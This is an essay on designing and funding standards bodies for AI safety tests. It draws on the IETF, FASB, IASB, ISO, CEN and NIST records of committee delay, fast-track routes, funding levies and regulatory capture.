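*Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, examines why standards committees slow down, using the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a private body whose volunteers write many of the technical rules that computers use to communicate online. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF took longer and longer to agree on standards as the internet turned from a research network into a business.

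More complicated technology could have caused the same slowdown, so Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with documents it publishes only as information or experiments. The same kinds of groups write both, on similar subjects, but only the standards carry the IETF's endorsement, which can be worth a lot to a company whose technology they favor. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each group was. More commercial groups took longer to produce standards, but he did not find the same pattern for the other documents. This suggests that much of the delay came from companies competing over whose designs would be adopted.

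His explanation is that consensus lets each participant hold out for the version it prefers, and holding out becomes more worthwhile as the stakes rise. The study is observational, and internet standards differ from safety tests. Companies that need their products to work together lose money while they argue, so they have some reason to settle. An AI developer may be happy to have no standard, so delays could be longer for safety tests.

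Simcoe's result also implies that legal recognition slows a committee down, because each clause matters more to the companies that must follow it. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a group that wrote good voluntary guidance quickly will work as fast once its standards are mandatory. Majority voting should help but is not enough on its own. FASB uses it and still took seven and a half years to finish its credit losses standard.

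### Faster routes

FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, which handles narrow questions, is quicker than a full board project. In May 2017, for example, it took up how a company should account for the cost of setting up software that it rents over the internet. FASB issued the answer about fifteen months later, in August 2018.

Quick answers can spread beyond the problem they were meant to solve. In 1990, the task force answered a question about leasing arrangements, which led accountants to treat an outside investment of 3 percent as enough for a company to keep a separate entity off its accounts. They then used the figure for many other kinds of deals, and Enron built many of its hidden partnerships around it. FASB did not replace the test until 2003. If an AI task force settled a small point, such as how many attempts to allow on a chemistry task, evaluators could easily copy the number into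 tests where it made no sense.

ISO's equivalent is the technical specification, which a committee can publish when a subject is still changing or when members cannot agree on a full standard. It needs a two-thirds vote in the committee but no ballot of all ISO's members, and the committee reviews it after three years instead of five. In 2025, SC 42 published one on explaining AI decisions, and it is preparing another on the risks of generative AI. In Europe, a technical specification lacks the main legal benefit of a standard, because only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard.

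NIST publishes early drafts that people can use while it revises them. Evaluators could adopt the advice on benchmarks in AI 800-2 before the final version came out, and tell NIST what went wrong in practice. This is probably the best of the faster routes for a new kind of test. It works because nobody gets fined for departing from a draft. A regulator could keep some of that freedom by requiring developers to run a draft test and report the results for a year before any penalty depends on them.

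### Keeping up with new models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, four to seven months apart. At that pace, a developer would release at least five leading models during one 36-month ISO project. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that the usual standards cycle is not fit for what AI needs.

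However, a standard does not have to change with every model. Accounting rules for loans still work when a bank invents a new kind of mortgage, as long as their principles cover it. A standard needs updating when a new model breaks an assumption in the test. The first version of o1 did this because it could spend more time reasoning before it answered, which often improved its answers. A test standard from 2023 would probably not have specified how much reasoning to allow.

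One solution is to split the standard into a stable core and a technical annex that the standard setter can revise often. For the toxin test, the core would define the capability, the evaluator's access, the rules for calculating sample size and the form of the report. The annex would hold the tasks, the current elicitation methods and settings such as reasoning time. The standard setter could consult for a year or more on the core, which contains most of the value judgments, and for a few weeks on a change to the annex.

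NIST used this design in FIPS 140-2, its 2001 standard for the encryption devices and software that protect sensitive federal data. The standard listed the approved algorithms in annexes, which NIST updated many times without reopening the main text. The main text remained in place until NIST issued a successor in 2019.

The same standard also shows how an annex can go wrong. One of the approved methods for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, appears to have contained a back door for the National Security Agency. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the weakness in 2007, but NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Being able to revise an annex quickly helps little if nobody acts on warnings, and anyone who wants to weaken a standard has reason to target an annex, because it gets less attention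 than the core and may matter more.

An AI annex would need its own rules on which version applies on the day a developer releases a model. The standard setter would also have to keep results comparable, which it could do by running both the old and new tasks on the same model whenever it changes them. For example, if model A scores 60 percent on the old tasks and 45 percent on the new ones, and model B later scores 50 percent on the new tasks, B is probably more capable than A, even though its score is lower than A's original 60.

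Whether this is practical depends on the form of recognition. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after adoption, so under the EU's procedure, the latest version of an annex updated every six months would be awaiting approval half the time. Updates would take even longer under US rules that name a single edition. Standing recognition like FASB's would avoid the delay, but the regulator would no longer check each version. A compromise would be to let annex changes take effect immediately and give the regulator a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to reject them.

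## Who pays the standard setter

A standard setter that revises its tests every few months needs permanent technical staff and a dependable income to pay them. Anyone who can cut that income has leverage over the standards, even if they contribute none of it. For example, listed companies pay the Financial Accounting Standards Board's levy but cannot withhold it, and the most serious recent threat to the board's funding came from members of Congress.

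### From donations to a levy

Until 2002, FASB depended on publication sales and donations. By the end of that period, sales brought in roughly two-thirds of its income, and accounting firms and companies gave much of the rest. The trustees of its parent foundation did the fundraising, so board members did not have to ask for money from people who wanted something from them. But a donor who disliked a standard could still give less the next year.

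Congress replaced the donations with a compulsory fee in section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each listed company pays in proportion to its market value:

company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay)

Each company's market value and the companies' combined market value are averages over the twelve months before the budget year. Suppose the total fee is $40 million and the paying companies are together worth $60 trillion. A company worth $3 trillion makes up 5 percent of that combined value, so it owes 5 percent of the fee, or $2 million. A company worth $600 million owes $400.

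CFO Dive (2026) reported that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in fees to support the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in 2024, an average of just under $5,000 each. The total fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by another 11 percent in 2026, to about $29 million. That covers a little over half of FASB's $55.3 million budget for 2026. The board also earns money from publishing and investments.

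A company cannot withhold FASB's fee over a standard it dislikes or offer to pay more in return for a favor. Even if the largest company escaped the fee, FASB could recover the money by charging the others about 5 percent more.

The act also limits FASB's income. According to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025), the fee cannot exceed the board's "recoverable budget expenses". FASB may have other income only if the SEC judges that the income does not endanger the board's actual or perceived independence. FASB's parent foundation has told the SEC that it accepts no contributions from the accounting profession.

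### A levy on five developers

The same formula would work less well for a body that wrote tests for the most advanced AI models, because so few companies build them. Suppose such a body needs $50 million a year and charges five developers of similar size. Each pays about $10 million. If one stops paying, either the other four pay 25 percent more or the standard setter loses a fifth of its budget.

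A compulsory levy would stop a developer from withdrawing its money. But a company billed $10 million has more reason to challenge the levy in court than one billed $5,000, and a long dispute over a fifth of the budget could force the standard setter to stop hiring. Five companies can also agree on a lobbying position much more easily than 8,706 can.

Less obviously, the standard setter would come to depend financially on the success of the companies it writes standards for. If a strict test kept one developer's best model off the market, that developer might shrink, and its share of the levy would shrink too. FASB doesn't have this problem, because no accounting standard is likely to put companies that make up a noticeable part of the stock market out of business.

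Market value is a poor basis for an AI levy. Alphabet's share price reflects its advertising business as well as its AI models, and a developer without listed shares has no market price. A legislature could instead base the levy on AI revenue or on the computing power used in training. Revenue is easier to audit, but a levy on it would miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. A levy on computing power would cover that model, but developers would have a reason to dispute how the regulator counts the computing power.

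Charging more companies would help most. If the five developers paid half of the $50 million and 500 large business users of AI paid the other half, each developer's share would fall to a tenth of the total and each user would pay $50,000. The users would also have an interest in tests that work, much as investors do in reliable accounts. But many of them would be suppliers, customers or shareholders of the developers, so they would not be entirely independent.

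### Budget review as leverage

FASB's trustees approved its 2025 budget on November 19, 2024 and sent it to the SEC three days later. On January 17, 2025, the SEC determined that the fee was consistent with section 109. This annual review lets a public authority check that a private body is not overcharging the companies that have to pay it, but it also gives politicians a chance to interfere.

The SEC has more control over the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, because it approves the board's budget. According to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget* (2026), the SEC cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the board's fee by 18.4 percent. It also cut board members' pay by 42 percent and the chairman's by 52 percent. Some observers saw the cuts as a way to weaken enforcement. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that FASB's smaller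 reduction looked like ordinary cost-cutting, whereas the SEC wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less".

Pay cuts on that scale would especially hurt an AI standard setter, which would compete with developers for staff. A legislature that copied the American accounting system would therefore have to decide whether the regulator should review only the levy or also approve salaries. If the regulator approved salaries, it could cut them to drive away the people writing a test it disliked, without objecting to the test itself.

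Even a private levy can fall under federal budget rules. The White House budget office decided that automatic spending cuts under a 2011 law apply to FASB's fee and the PCAOB's budget. The SEC put the PCAOB's cut for 2026 at 5.7 percent, or $20.6 million. The cuts mostly delay spending, because the $22.8 million the PCAOB had to hold back in 2025 became available in 2026.

Congress tried more direct pressure in July 2025. FASB had issued a standard in 2023 that requires companies to break down the income taxes they pay to federal, state and foreign governments, and to name each jurisdiction that receives 5 percent or more of the total. Investors supported the standard, but business lobbyists did not. Fifteen House Republicans had urged the board to drop the plan, arguing that foreign competitors would learn too much about US companies' tax strategies.

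Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported that the House Appropriations Committee responded to the tax disclosure standard with a spending proposal that would bar the SEC from approving FASB's annual budget unless the board withdrew the standard. The committee said the standard was "not aligned with the statutory requirements" of Sarbanes-Oxley.

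The proposal exploited a gap in section 109. Under that section, FASB does not need Congress to appropriate its money. The SEC does need appropriations, however, so Congress can forbid it to spend anything on reviewing FASB's budget. Without that review, FASB probably could not collect its fee.

FASB kept the standard. In November 2025 its chair, Richard Jones, was asked whether the board might withdraw it under serious pressure. He said he couldn't speculate, but that the standard was in force and companies would apply it in that year's accounts. CFO Dive reported that the spending bill President Trump signed the same week left out the threat. *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (Flook and Leddy, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the committee had dropped the threat from its bill for the next fiscal year too.

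The levy may not have protected the board. The threat never became law, so nobody knows whether FASB would have held out through a year without the fee. The timing also helped. Companies were already preparing their first disclosures, and one campaigner for financial transparency predicted that lawmakers would lose interest once those came out. An AI standard setter would be more exposed because it would issue new tests often, and at any given time some would not yet be in use.

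Lawmakers should be able to overrule a private board's standard if they think it is wrong, but they can do that by passing a law against the standard, which leaves the board's other work alone. A threat to the whole budget puts every project at risk and encourages the board to avoid subjects that powerful companies care about. A statute for an AI board could reduce this danger by letting the previous year's levy continue automatically unless the regulator objected by a fixed date. Congress could still abolish the levy, but it would have to do so openly.

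### International accounting without a levy

The IASB, which writes the accounting standards that most countries outside the US use, has no power to tax. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, asks governments and companies for contributions and earns money by licensing the standards. Just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the standards help to fund the board (IFRS Foundation, 2025), and the others use them for free.

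| IASB income in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions | £13.5 million | 48% |
| Licensing and other earned revenue | £12.2 million | 43% |
| Companies and other contributors | £2.6 million | 9% |

The IASB spent £1.4 million more than it received in 2025, according to the IFRS Foundation's annual report, which ranks lack of funding as the organization's greatest risk. The foundation as a whole had reserves of £49 million, enough to cover about nine months of spending.

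Corporate donations are now a small part of the total, but their history explains why people worry about them. In early 2001 the foundation's fundraisers asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. In an email made public the following year, Enron's lead auditor at Arthur Andersen wrote that the company's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring formal or informal access to the people setting the standards. In 2025 the foundation's trustees decided to rename their network of corporate supporters the Corporate Donors programme and give it an entirely philanthropic focus. This makes it clearer that companies should expect nothing in return, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

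The larger risk today may come from governments. In September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins threatened to reconsider a 2007 decision that lets foreign companies report to American investors under IASB standards without reconciling their figures to US rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025), he argued that the decision had depended on reliable funding for the IASB.

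Atkins's complaint was partly about the subjects the foundation covers. Besides its accounting board, the foundation runs the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for reporting on climate and similar risks. Atkins wanted the foundation to put the accounting board first, "rather than specious and speculative issues" (Cooley, *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*). The foundation replied that it funded the two boards separately and was halfway through a two-year program to secure its finances.

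Atkins had reason to worry about the foundation's funding. It had lost £2 million in 2024, and its trustees were discussing how to respond to falling contributions to the IASB. But weak finances also make a standard setter easy to pressure, because a critic can present an objection to its agenda as concern about its budget. FASB's levy makes that argument harder for the SEC to use.

The sustainability board depends even more on particular donors. Philanthropies supplied 17 percent of its £37.8 million income in 2025, and governments that provided early funding helped it open offices in their cities, including Beijing, Frankfurt and Montreal. An international AI standard setter would probably be tempted by similar offers. Governments with large AI industries could afford to host it, but they would also have the most to lose from a strict test.

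In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation's trustees approved a five-year plan. Under a principle of shared responsibility, they will seek money from every jurisdiction that has adopted the standards and from financial firms that benefit from them (IFRS Foundation, 2026). They will also expand licensing and draw on the IASB's reserves in the meantime, and they expect to shrink each board from fourteen members to ten by 2028. The plan is reasonable, but jurisdictions that have paid nothing for years can continue to pay nothing.

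### Selling the text

CEN and CENELEC get their money mainly from their members, the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, and from the European Commission, which gives grants for work on standards it has requested. National bodies fund their share partly by selling the finished standards. ISO collects subscriptions from its members and a share of the income from sales. Companies also subsidize the work outside these budgets by paying the salaries of most of the experts who write the standards. If 200 experts each cost their employers €150,000 a year and spent a tenth of their time on JTC 21, that subsidy would be worth €3 million a year.

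The advantage of sales over donations is that no single buyer matters much, but some standards would sell far better than others. Thousands of companies might buy a standard for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286. A test of whether an advanced model can help someone make a toxin would interest only a few developers, evaluators and researchers. The fourteen AI standards that Hadfield and Clark bought cost about $180 each. At that price, 500 sales of the test would bring in $90,000, which would not pay for one specialist. A standard setter that relies on sales therefore has a financial reason to write management standards, even if the public most needs tests.

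Selling standards also conflicts with the idea that people should be able to read the law. The Court of Justice's Public.Resource.Org judgment of March 2024 gave the public free access to harmonised standards, which put income from sales in doubt. *Is It Really All About the Money*, a legal analysis of the ruling, predicted profound consequences for standards organizations that finance their work through sales.

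Lawyers for the two groups that won the case went further, claiming in a press release that Euronews (2024) quoted that the outcome would require a "full reset" of the European system, because national bodies could no longer sell documents that the Commission had to give away. CEN and CENELEC (2024) read the judgment much more narrowly. In their view, it required access but left their copyright intact, so they could still stop others from copying or republishing the standards.

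So far the narrow reading has protected their income. Only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards that CEN and CENELEC maintained in early 2026, about 14 percent, were harmonised. *The end of the “paywall” for standards*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that DIN, the German standards body, lets people read 446 of the harmonised standards free online but charges for downloads and printed copies. The head of DIN's sales arm said the ruling had not yet hurt its finances.

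National bodies are preparing for lower sales in different ways. Slovenia now uses tax revenue to make harmonised standards free. Britain's BSI, France's AFNOR and Spain's AENOR earn most of their money from certification, training and similar services. DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality. It is developing AI tools to help customers search standards, and it offers "sponsored access", in which a ministry or industry association pays so others can read a standard for free.

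Certification income deserves particular suspicion in AI. A body that writes a standard and sells certificates under it earns more if the standard makes companies buy certificates, and more still if most of them can pass. Sponsored access looks safer as long as the sponsor pays only after the standard is finished, because a sponsor that promised money during drafting would be a donor with an interest in the result.

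The court extended its reasoning in April 2026, in the long-running Dutch case over cigarette tests. It ruled that people must have free access to the ISO methods that an EU directive makes compulsory, and that the EU must bear the cost (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But the anti-smoking campaigners could not rely on a different way of measuring emissions to get filter cigarettes withdrawn, because they had been able to read the ISO methods. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling and again stressed that it did not affect copyright.

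If the EU has to pay for access, part of the cost of standards moves from buyers to taxpayers, and the Commission gains influence as the customer. That may be worthwhile for AI tests, because outside researchers need to read the tests to find faults in them. It would also make the standards bodies' income subject to the EU's budget negotiations.

To limit the damage, ISO and IEC sued the Commission on December 6, 2024 over its handling of requests for access to international standards. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue, among other things, that the Commission should have consulted them, considered whether the public interest in harmonised standards also applies to international ones, and assessed the possible harm to international relations. The case still appears to be pending. It matters for AI because CEN can adopt an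 ISO text whole, and ISO will be less willing to allow that if adoption means giving the text away.

American publishers face a similar problem. KAN reports that in April 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against ASTM International, a large private standards organization, in its dispute with UpCodes, a service that reproduces building codes. The court held that fair use takes precedence over the publisher's commercial rights once a state writes a private standard into law.

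The EU may change the system by legislation. EESC (2026) reports that a Commission official said at a March 2026 hearing that a planned revision of the rules should put the court's judgments into practice and that standards should be public and free. The Commission published its proposal in October, and Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and would let other standards organizations contribute. More contributors could speed up the work but would also leave CEN and CENELEC with less control over the texts their members sell.

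### NIST and the annual budget

NIST gives its AI guidance away because taxpayers have already paid for it. No developer can directly cut NIST's budget, but Congress sets it every year. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave NIST about $1.46 billion, roughly 10 percent less than the year before, and set aside up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute. NIST lost staff in the government-wide cuts of 2025, and that May the White House asked Congress to cut another $325 million.

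Ten million dollars would cover only a third of the cost of 60 technical specialists at an average of $500,000 each, including overheads, before any spending on computing power. An underfunded agency also has more reason to accept help in kind. When a company such as Scale AI offers NIST's AI center a ready-made chemistry benchmark, the center saves the cost of building one, but the company has chosen the questions.

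Having industry cover an agency's costs would not by itself free the agency's budget from congressional control. Fees on securities trading offset the SEC's spending, so it adds nothing to the deficit, but Congress still decides how much the SEC may spend. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed cutting that amount from $2.149 billion to $2.026 billion. FASB, by contrast, receives the money from its levy without an appropriation.

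| Body | Main support | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| FASB until 2002 | Publication sales, donations | Donors, including accounting firms |
| FASB since 2002 | Compulsory fee on listed companies, publishing, investments | The SEC, through its review; Congress |
| IASB | Voluntary contributions, licensing | Any contributing government or company |
| CEN and CENELEC | Members' fees, Commission grants, experts' unpaid time | Member bodies, the Commission, the experts' employers |
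| ISO | Members' subscriptions, sales, experts' unpaid time | Member bodies, buyers, the experts' employers |
| NIST | Annual appropriations | Congress |

### Money for definitions and money for tools

American proposals for an AI standards body differ on whether developers should pay for it. The plan Demis Hassabis published in July 2026 is modeled on FINRA, which brokers fund and the SEC oversees. Its supporters can reasonably argue that the companies creating the risk should pay for the body and can afford salaries that the government cannot.

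Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, propose that only neutral, non-industry sources should fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could instead pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organization such as MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Every evaluator could then use the same tools, which would make their results easier to compare.

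Taken literally, their rule would forbid an AI standard setter funded like FASB. They write that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence how the standards are set, and a levy on developers consists of such dollars. FASB's money comes largely from the companies whose accounts it governs. Its experience since 2002 suggests that whether the payers can choose to stop matters most, and that the source of the money matters less. But the case for the stricter rule is stronger in AI than in accounting, because there are only five main payers.

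Neutral funding is hard to find. Congress could appropriate the money, but then the standard setter would have NIST's problem. Philanthropists could donate it, but some of those most interested in AI safety have stakes in the industry. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A broad levy on businesses that use AI would nearly satisfy the rule, although some of their money also depends on AI.

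Separating definitions from tools is also difficult. Suppose developers pay for testing software that handles short conversations well but cannot run an AI agent for a week. A standard setter with a small budget will be inclined to write tests that the software can run, so the developers will have influenced the definition of "tested" even though they paid only for the software. To avoid this, the standard setter needs enough money of its own to commission missing tools, and it should decide what to measure before looking at what the available software can do.

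To make industry funding safer, Nguyen and colleagues add that any agreement should tie several years of a company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either. Otherwise, a developer facing an unwelcome test could keep paying but stop letting anyone examine its newest model.

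## What accounting's record shows about capture

Companies that cannot persuade FASB often turn to Congress, as they did over tax disclosure. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018) found 49 bills since 1993 that proposed a different accounting treatment. Most accounting disputes never reach Congress, but those that do include FASB's clearest retreats, so they are the best place to look for capture.

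### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

An employee stock option is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed today. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $50, the employee gains $30 a share at the other shareholders' expense. For decades, US companies could usually grant options without recording any cost. In June 1993, FASB proposed that companies deduct the options' estimated value from profit.

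Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, objected in letters and at hearings, and the large audit firms took their side. The board kept to its plan. The companies also lobbied Congress, and in May 1994 the Senate passed a nonbinding resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to 9. That October, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard. In December, the board gave up on requiring companies to expense options, and its 1995 standard let them report the cost in a footnote instead. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman, had urged FASB to back down and later called doing so his biggest mistake in the job.

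FASB tried again in March 2003, after the collapse of Enron. Eight days after it announced the project, two members of the House introduced a bill to block new standards on options. The bill had 111 sponsors but never got out of subcommittee. A second bill, in November, would have made companies record the cost of options only for their five highest-paid executives. The House passed it in July 2004 by 312 votes to 111, but the Senate did not. In December FASB required companies to expense options for all employees.

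Corporate money does not fully explain the House vote. Bischof and colleagues compared the campaign donations and voting records of each bill's sponsors. The second bill's new sponsors had about the same ties to interested companies as the original sponsors, but were significantly more liberal. They probably joined because the second bill might restrain executive pay.

Any of four changes could explain why the board won in 2004 after losing in 1994. By 2004 it had the compulsory levy, so unhappy companies could no longer cut their donations. But the scandals had also discredited option pay, the IASB had already adopted a similar standard, and shareholders at a number of companies had voted for expensing.

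### Fair value in 2009

Fair value accounting records an asset at the price it would fetch today. When the market for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, banks that used this method had to report large losses, which reduced the capital they had to meet their regulators' requirements. Bankers argued that the prices reflected panic and forced sales.

Opponents of fair value accounting first failed to convince the SEC to suspend it. In September 2008, 65 members of Congress asked for a suspension. The bank rescue law of October 3 allowed the SEC to grant one and ordered a study, which concluded that fair value had not played a meaningful part in the financial turmoil.

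The banks then lobbied harder in Congress. On March 12, 2009, a House subcommittee questioned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz. Edward Yingling, then president of the American Bankers Association, later said, "We worked that hearing." At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman warned that if the standard setters did not act, Congress would "have no other option than to act itself".

FASB published its proposals within a week, allowed about two weeks for comments, and approved the changes on April 2, 2009. Banks got more freedom to use their own estimates when markets were inactive, and could keep more of their losses out of reported profit. Two of the five board members at the time voted against the change on losses. The board gave way in three weeks, although it had resisted Congress for months in the earlier fight over options.

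Bischof and colleagues searched for public statements on fair value by House members between September 2008 and April 2009. Of 434 members, 139 had taken a position, nearly all of them critical. The researchers measured each member's ideology by past votes and ties to the financial industry by campaign donations. In the fall of 2008, the critics tended to be conservatives, many of whom saw looser accounting as an alternative to a taxpayer bailout. Donations explained much more of the activity in the spring, after Congress had settled the bailout question and only the technical dispute remained. Companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so this does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind.

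Bank regulators, not FASB, decide how much capital a bank needs. But they had tied their requirements to figures calculated under FASB's standards, so a dispute about capital became a dispute about measurement. The same could happen to an AI standard setter that only specified how to measure a model's abilities and let the government set the pass mark. Once a law attached consequences to the score, developers would have a reason to fight over how evaluators calculate it.

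### Goodwill, 1999 to 2001

If a company pays $1 billion for a business whose identifiable assets, after debts, are worth $600 million, the other $400 million is goodwill. Spreading that cost over 20 years reduces the buyer's reported profit by $20 million a year. Companies could avoid the charge by using pooling, the merger accounting method that had divided FASB's predecessor in 1970. Some companies restructured deals to qualify.

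In September 1999, FASB proposed to abolish pooling and to cut the longest period for writing off goodwill from 40 years to 20. About 60 percent of the companies that commented opposed abolishing pooling. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings in the spring of 2000, and only FASB supported the plan at the Senate hearing. In October, House members introduced a bill to delay it, and thirteen senators asked the board to wait.

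Meanwhile, groups that included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Cisco and several large audit firms met with FASB and lobbied it to drop the yearly charge for goodwill. A company would instead write goodwill down only when its value had fallen, which accountants call impairment. Congress had given FASB a reason to compromise, and the board put the groups' proposal into a new draft in February 2001 and a final standard in June. It also abolished pooling, which by then only 14 percent of the companies commenting still defended.

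In *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (2007), the accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna tried to trace the result to particular companies. He identified 43 members of Congress who had pressed FASB to keep pooling, and collected data on donations from the political action committees (PACs) of 123 companies and trade associations that had commented on the first draft. Groups that favored pooling supplied 13.4 percent of the PAC money these 43 members received, compared with 8.9 percent for other members. The link held after he controlled for ideology and seats on the relevant congressional committees.

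He then looked at companies' comments on the second draft. Among those that commented again, 18 of the 31 that had defended pooling wanted a version of the impairment test close to the one FASB finally adopted, compared with eight of the 21 that had opposed pooling. Support for that version was also stronger among companies that would have more discretion under it.

That discretion could be considerable. Under the final standard, a company tests goodwill only if the whole division that holds it is worth less than its value in the accounts. Suppose a division is valued at $1 billion in the accounts but is worth $3 billion. If a business it bought for $400 million becomes worthless, the division is still worth $2.6 billion, so the company does not have to write anything off.

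Ramanna treats donations as evidence of which politicians and companies are allies, not as proof that anyone bought a position. He also cannot rule out that FASB offered the impairment test as a bargain to end pooling, as it had wanted to do all along. Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, found the evidence interesting but doubted that the companies had wanted room to manipulate their accounts, and offered a more benign explanation. Ramanna himself considers one innocent motive, which is that many people thought the yearly charge was arbitrary.

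Companies' later behavior suggests that the standard was weak, whatever the motive for it. Ramanna mentions 189 companies that wrote off no goodwill in 2002, even though their market value fell below their accounting value that year. FASB had predicted that managers would use their estimates to tell investors what they privately knew. *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment* (Ramanna and Watts, 2009) found no confirmation of this, and some evidence that managers served their own interests. *Goodwill Testing and Earnings under SFAS 142* (Cowan, Dilla and Jeffrey) concluded that write-offs reflected both economic conditions and managers' wish to shape reported earnings, and that the managers' wish appeared to be the stronger influence.

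| Dispute | Pressure on the board or the SEC | Pressure through Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options, 1993–95 | Letters and hearings | Senate resolution; bill to make the SEC approve each standard | Companies could use a footnote |
| Stock options, 2003–04 | Renewed objections from technology companies | Two bills, one of which passed the House | Companies had to record the expense |
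| Fair value, 2008–09 | Bank lobbying; SEC study rejected the main argument | Hearing and threat of legislation | FASB relaxed the rules |
| Goodwill, 1999–2001 | Letters, and meetings that offered an alternative | Hearings, a bill and a senators' letter | FASB abolished pooling but dropped the yearly charge |

FASB made concessions in three of these disputes, each time after Congress intervened. That partly weakens Gadinis's case for an independent AI standard setter as an alternative to a regulator under White House control. Such a body might be safer from the president, but developers could still influence it through Congress. The pattern may overstate the effect of congressional pressure, though, because companies take their most important fights to Congress and might have won some of them anyway.

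### Do members' careers shape the standards?

Capture could also come from inside the board, if members favored the industries they had worked in. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) looked for signs of this in 149 draft standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2007. They collected data on the careers and political affiliations of all 39 board members and all 41 SEC commissioners from the same period.

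They judged each draft on relevance and reliability, which often conflict. Accounting is relevant if it helps investors make decisions, and reliable if outsiders can trust the numbers. The current market value of an unusual asset may be highly relevant but hard to verify.

To avoid relying on their own opinion of the drafts, Allen and Ramanna used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They assumed that auditors raise their main concerns early, and scored each letter by how soon it complained that a draft would make accounts less reliable:

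score = 1 − (position of the first such complaint ÷ total words in the letter)

A complaint at word 100 of a 1,000-word letter scores 0.9, and a letter without one scores zero. The same scoring applies to comments about greater relevance. As a check, two research assistants who did not know the study's purpose also rated the drafts.

Boards with more members from investment banking and investment management proposed standards that auditors saw as more relevant but less reliable, partly because these members tended to propose fair value methods. A one standard deviation increase in their share of the board raised the score for lost reliability by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 74 percent of the average score of 0.07. The study found no such effect for former auditors, who made up about 40 percent of the board on average. Members who had donated to the Democratic Party seemed to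 favor reliability, but this result disappeared once the analysis included careers.

The finding on finance careers held when Allen and Ramanna left out each board member in turn, so no single person explains it, but it is still based on very few people. The board had no members who came directly from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they held nearly 30 percent of the seats. The financial industry was growing in the same years, which may have influenced both the choice of members and the demand for fair value. If so, the members' careers matter less than they appear to.

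The result is not clear evidence of capture either. Investment managers use company accounts, so a board that listens to them may be serving the people it is supposed to protect. But banks also own assets whose reported value depends on the standards. Someone from a company that both builds AI models and buys them from others would bring similarly mixed interests to an AI board.

Chakravarthy (2014), in *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, found a different problem: board members who joined after FASB finished its main statement of principles in 1985 voted less like their sponsoring organizations than earlier members had, and more like one another. The sponsors are the professional and business groups that historically elected the trustees who appoint the board. Chakravarthy compared 762 votes on 152 standards with the sponsors' positions. On 22 later standards that involved fair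 value, members cast 149 votes, and all but one of the dissents called for even more fair value.

Members were not voting as their sponsors wished, which passes the usual test for capture, but a board whose members all think alike can miss objections that an outsider would raise. Chakravarthy's evidence suggests that the trustees came to choose people who already shared the board's outlook, though he could not observe how they chose. An AI board could easily develop the same fault, because the people who know how to test advanced models come from a few companies and research groups. Rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent it, since the members might have no financial ties.

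### What comment letters can show

Researchers often study lobbying by comparing comment letters with the standard that follows. They record whether each letter supports or opposes a proposal, look at what changed between the draft and the final text, and check whose requests the changes match. Because the letters are public, these studies cost little to run and other researchers can repeat them.

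The letters do show who takes part. In *The IASB standard-setting literature*, Kabir reviewed 75 studies of the international board published between 2002 and 2023. Companies that prepare accounts sent the most letters, and investors and others who use accounts sent the fewest. One would expect this, because a company may save millions if a rule changes, while an investor who writes a good letter shares the benefit with every other investor.

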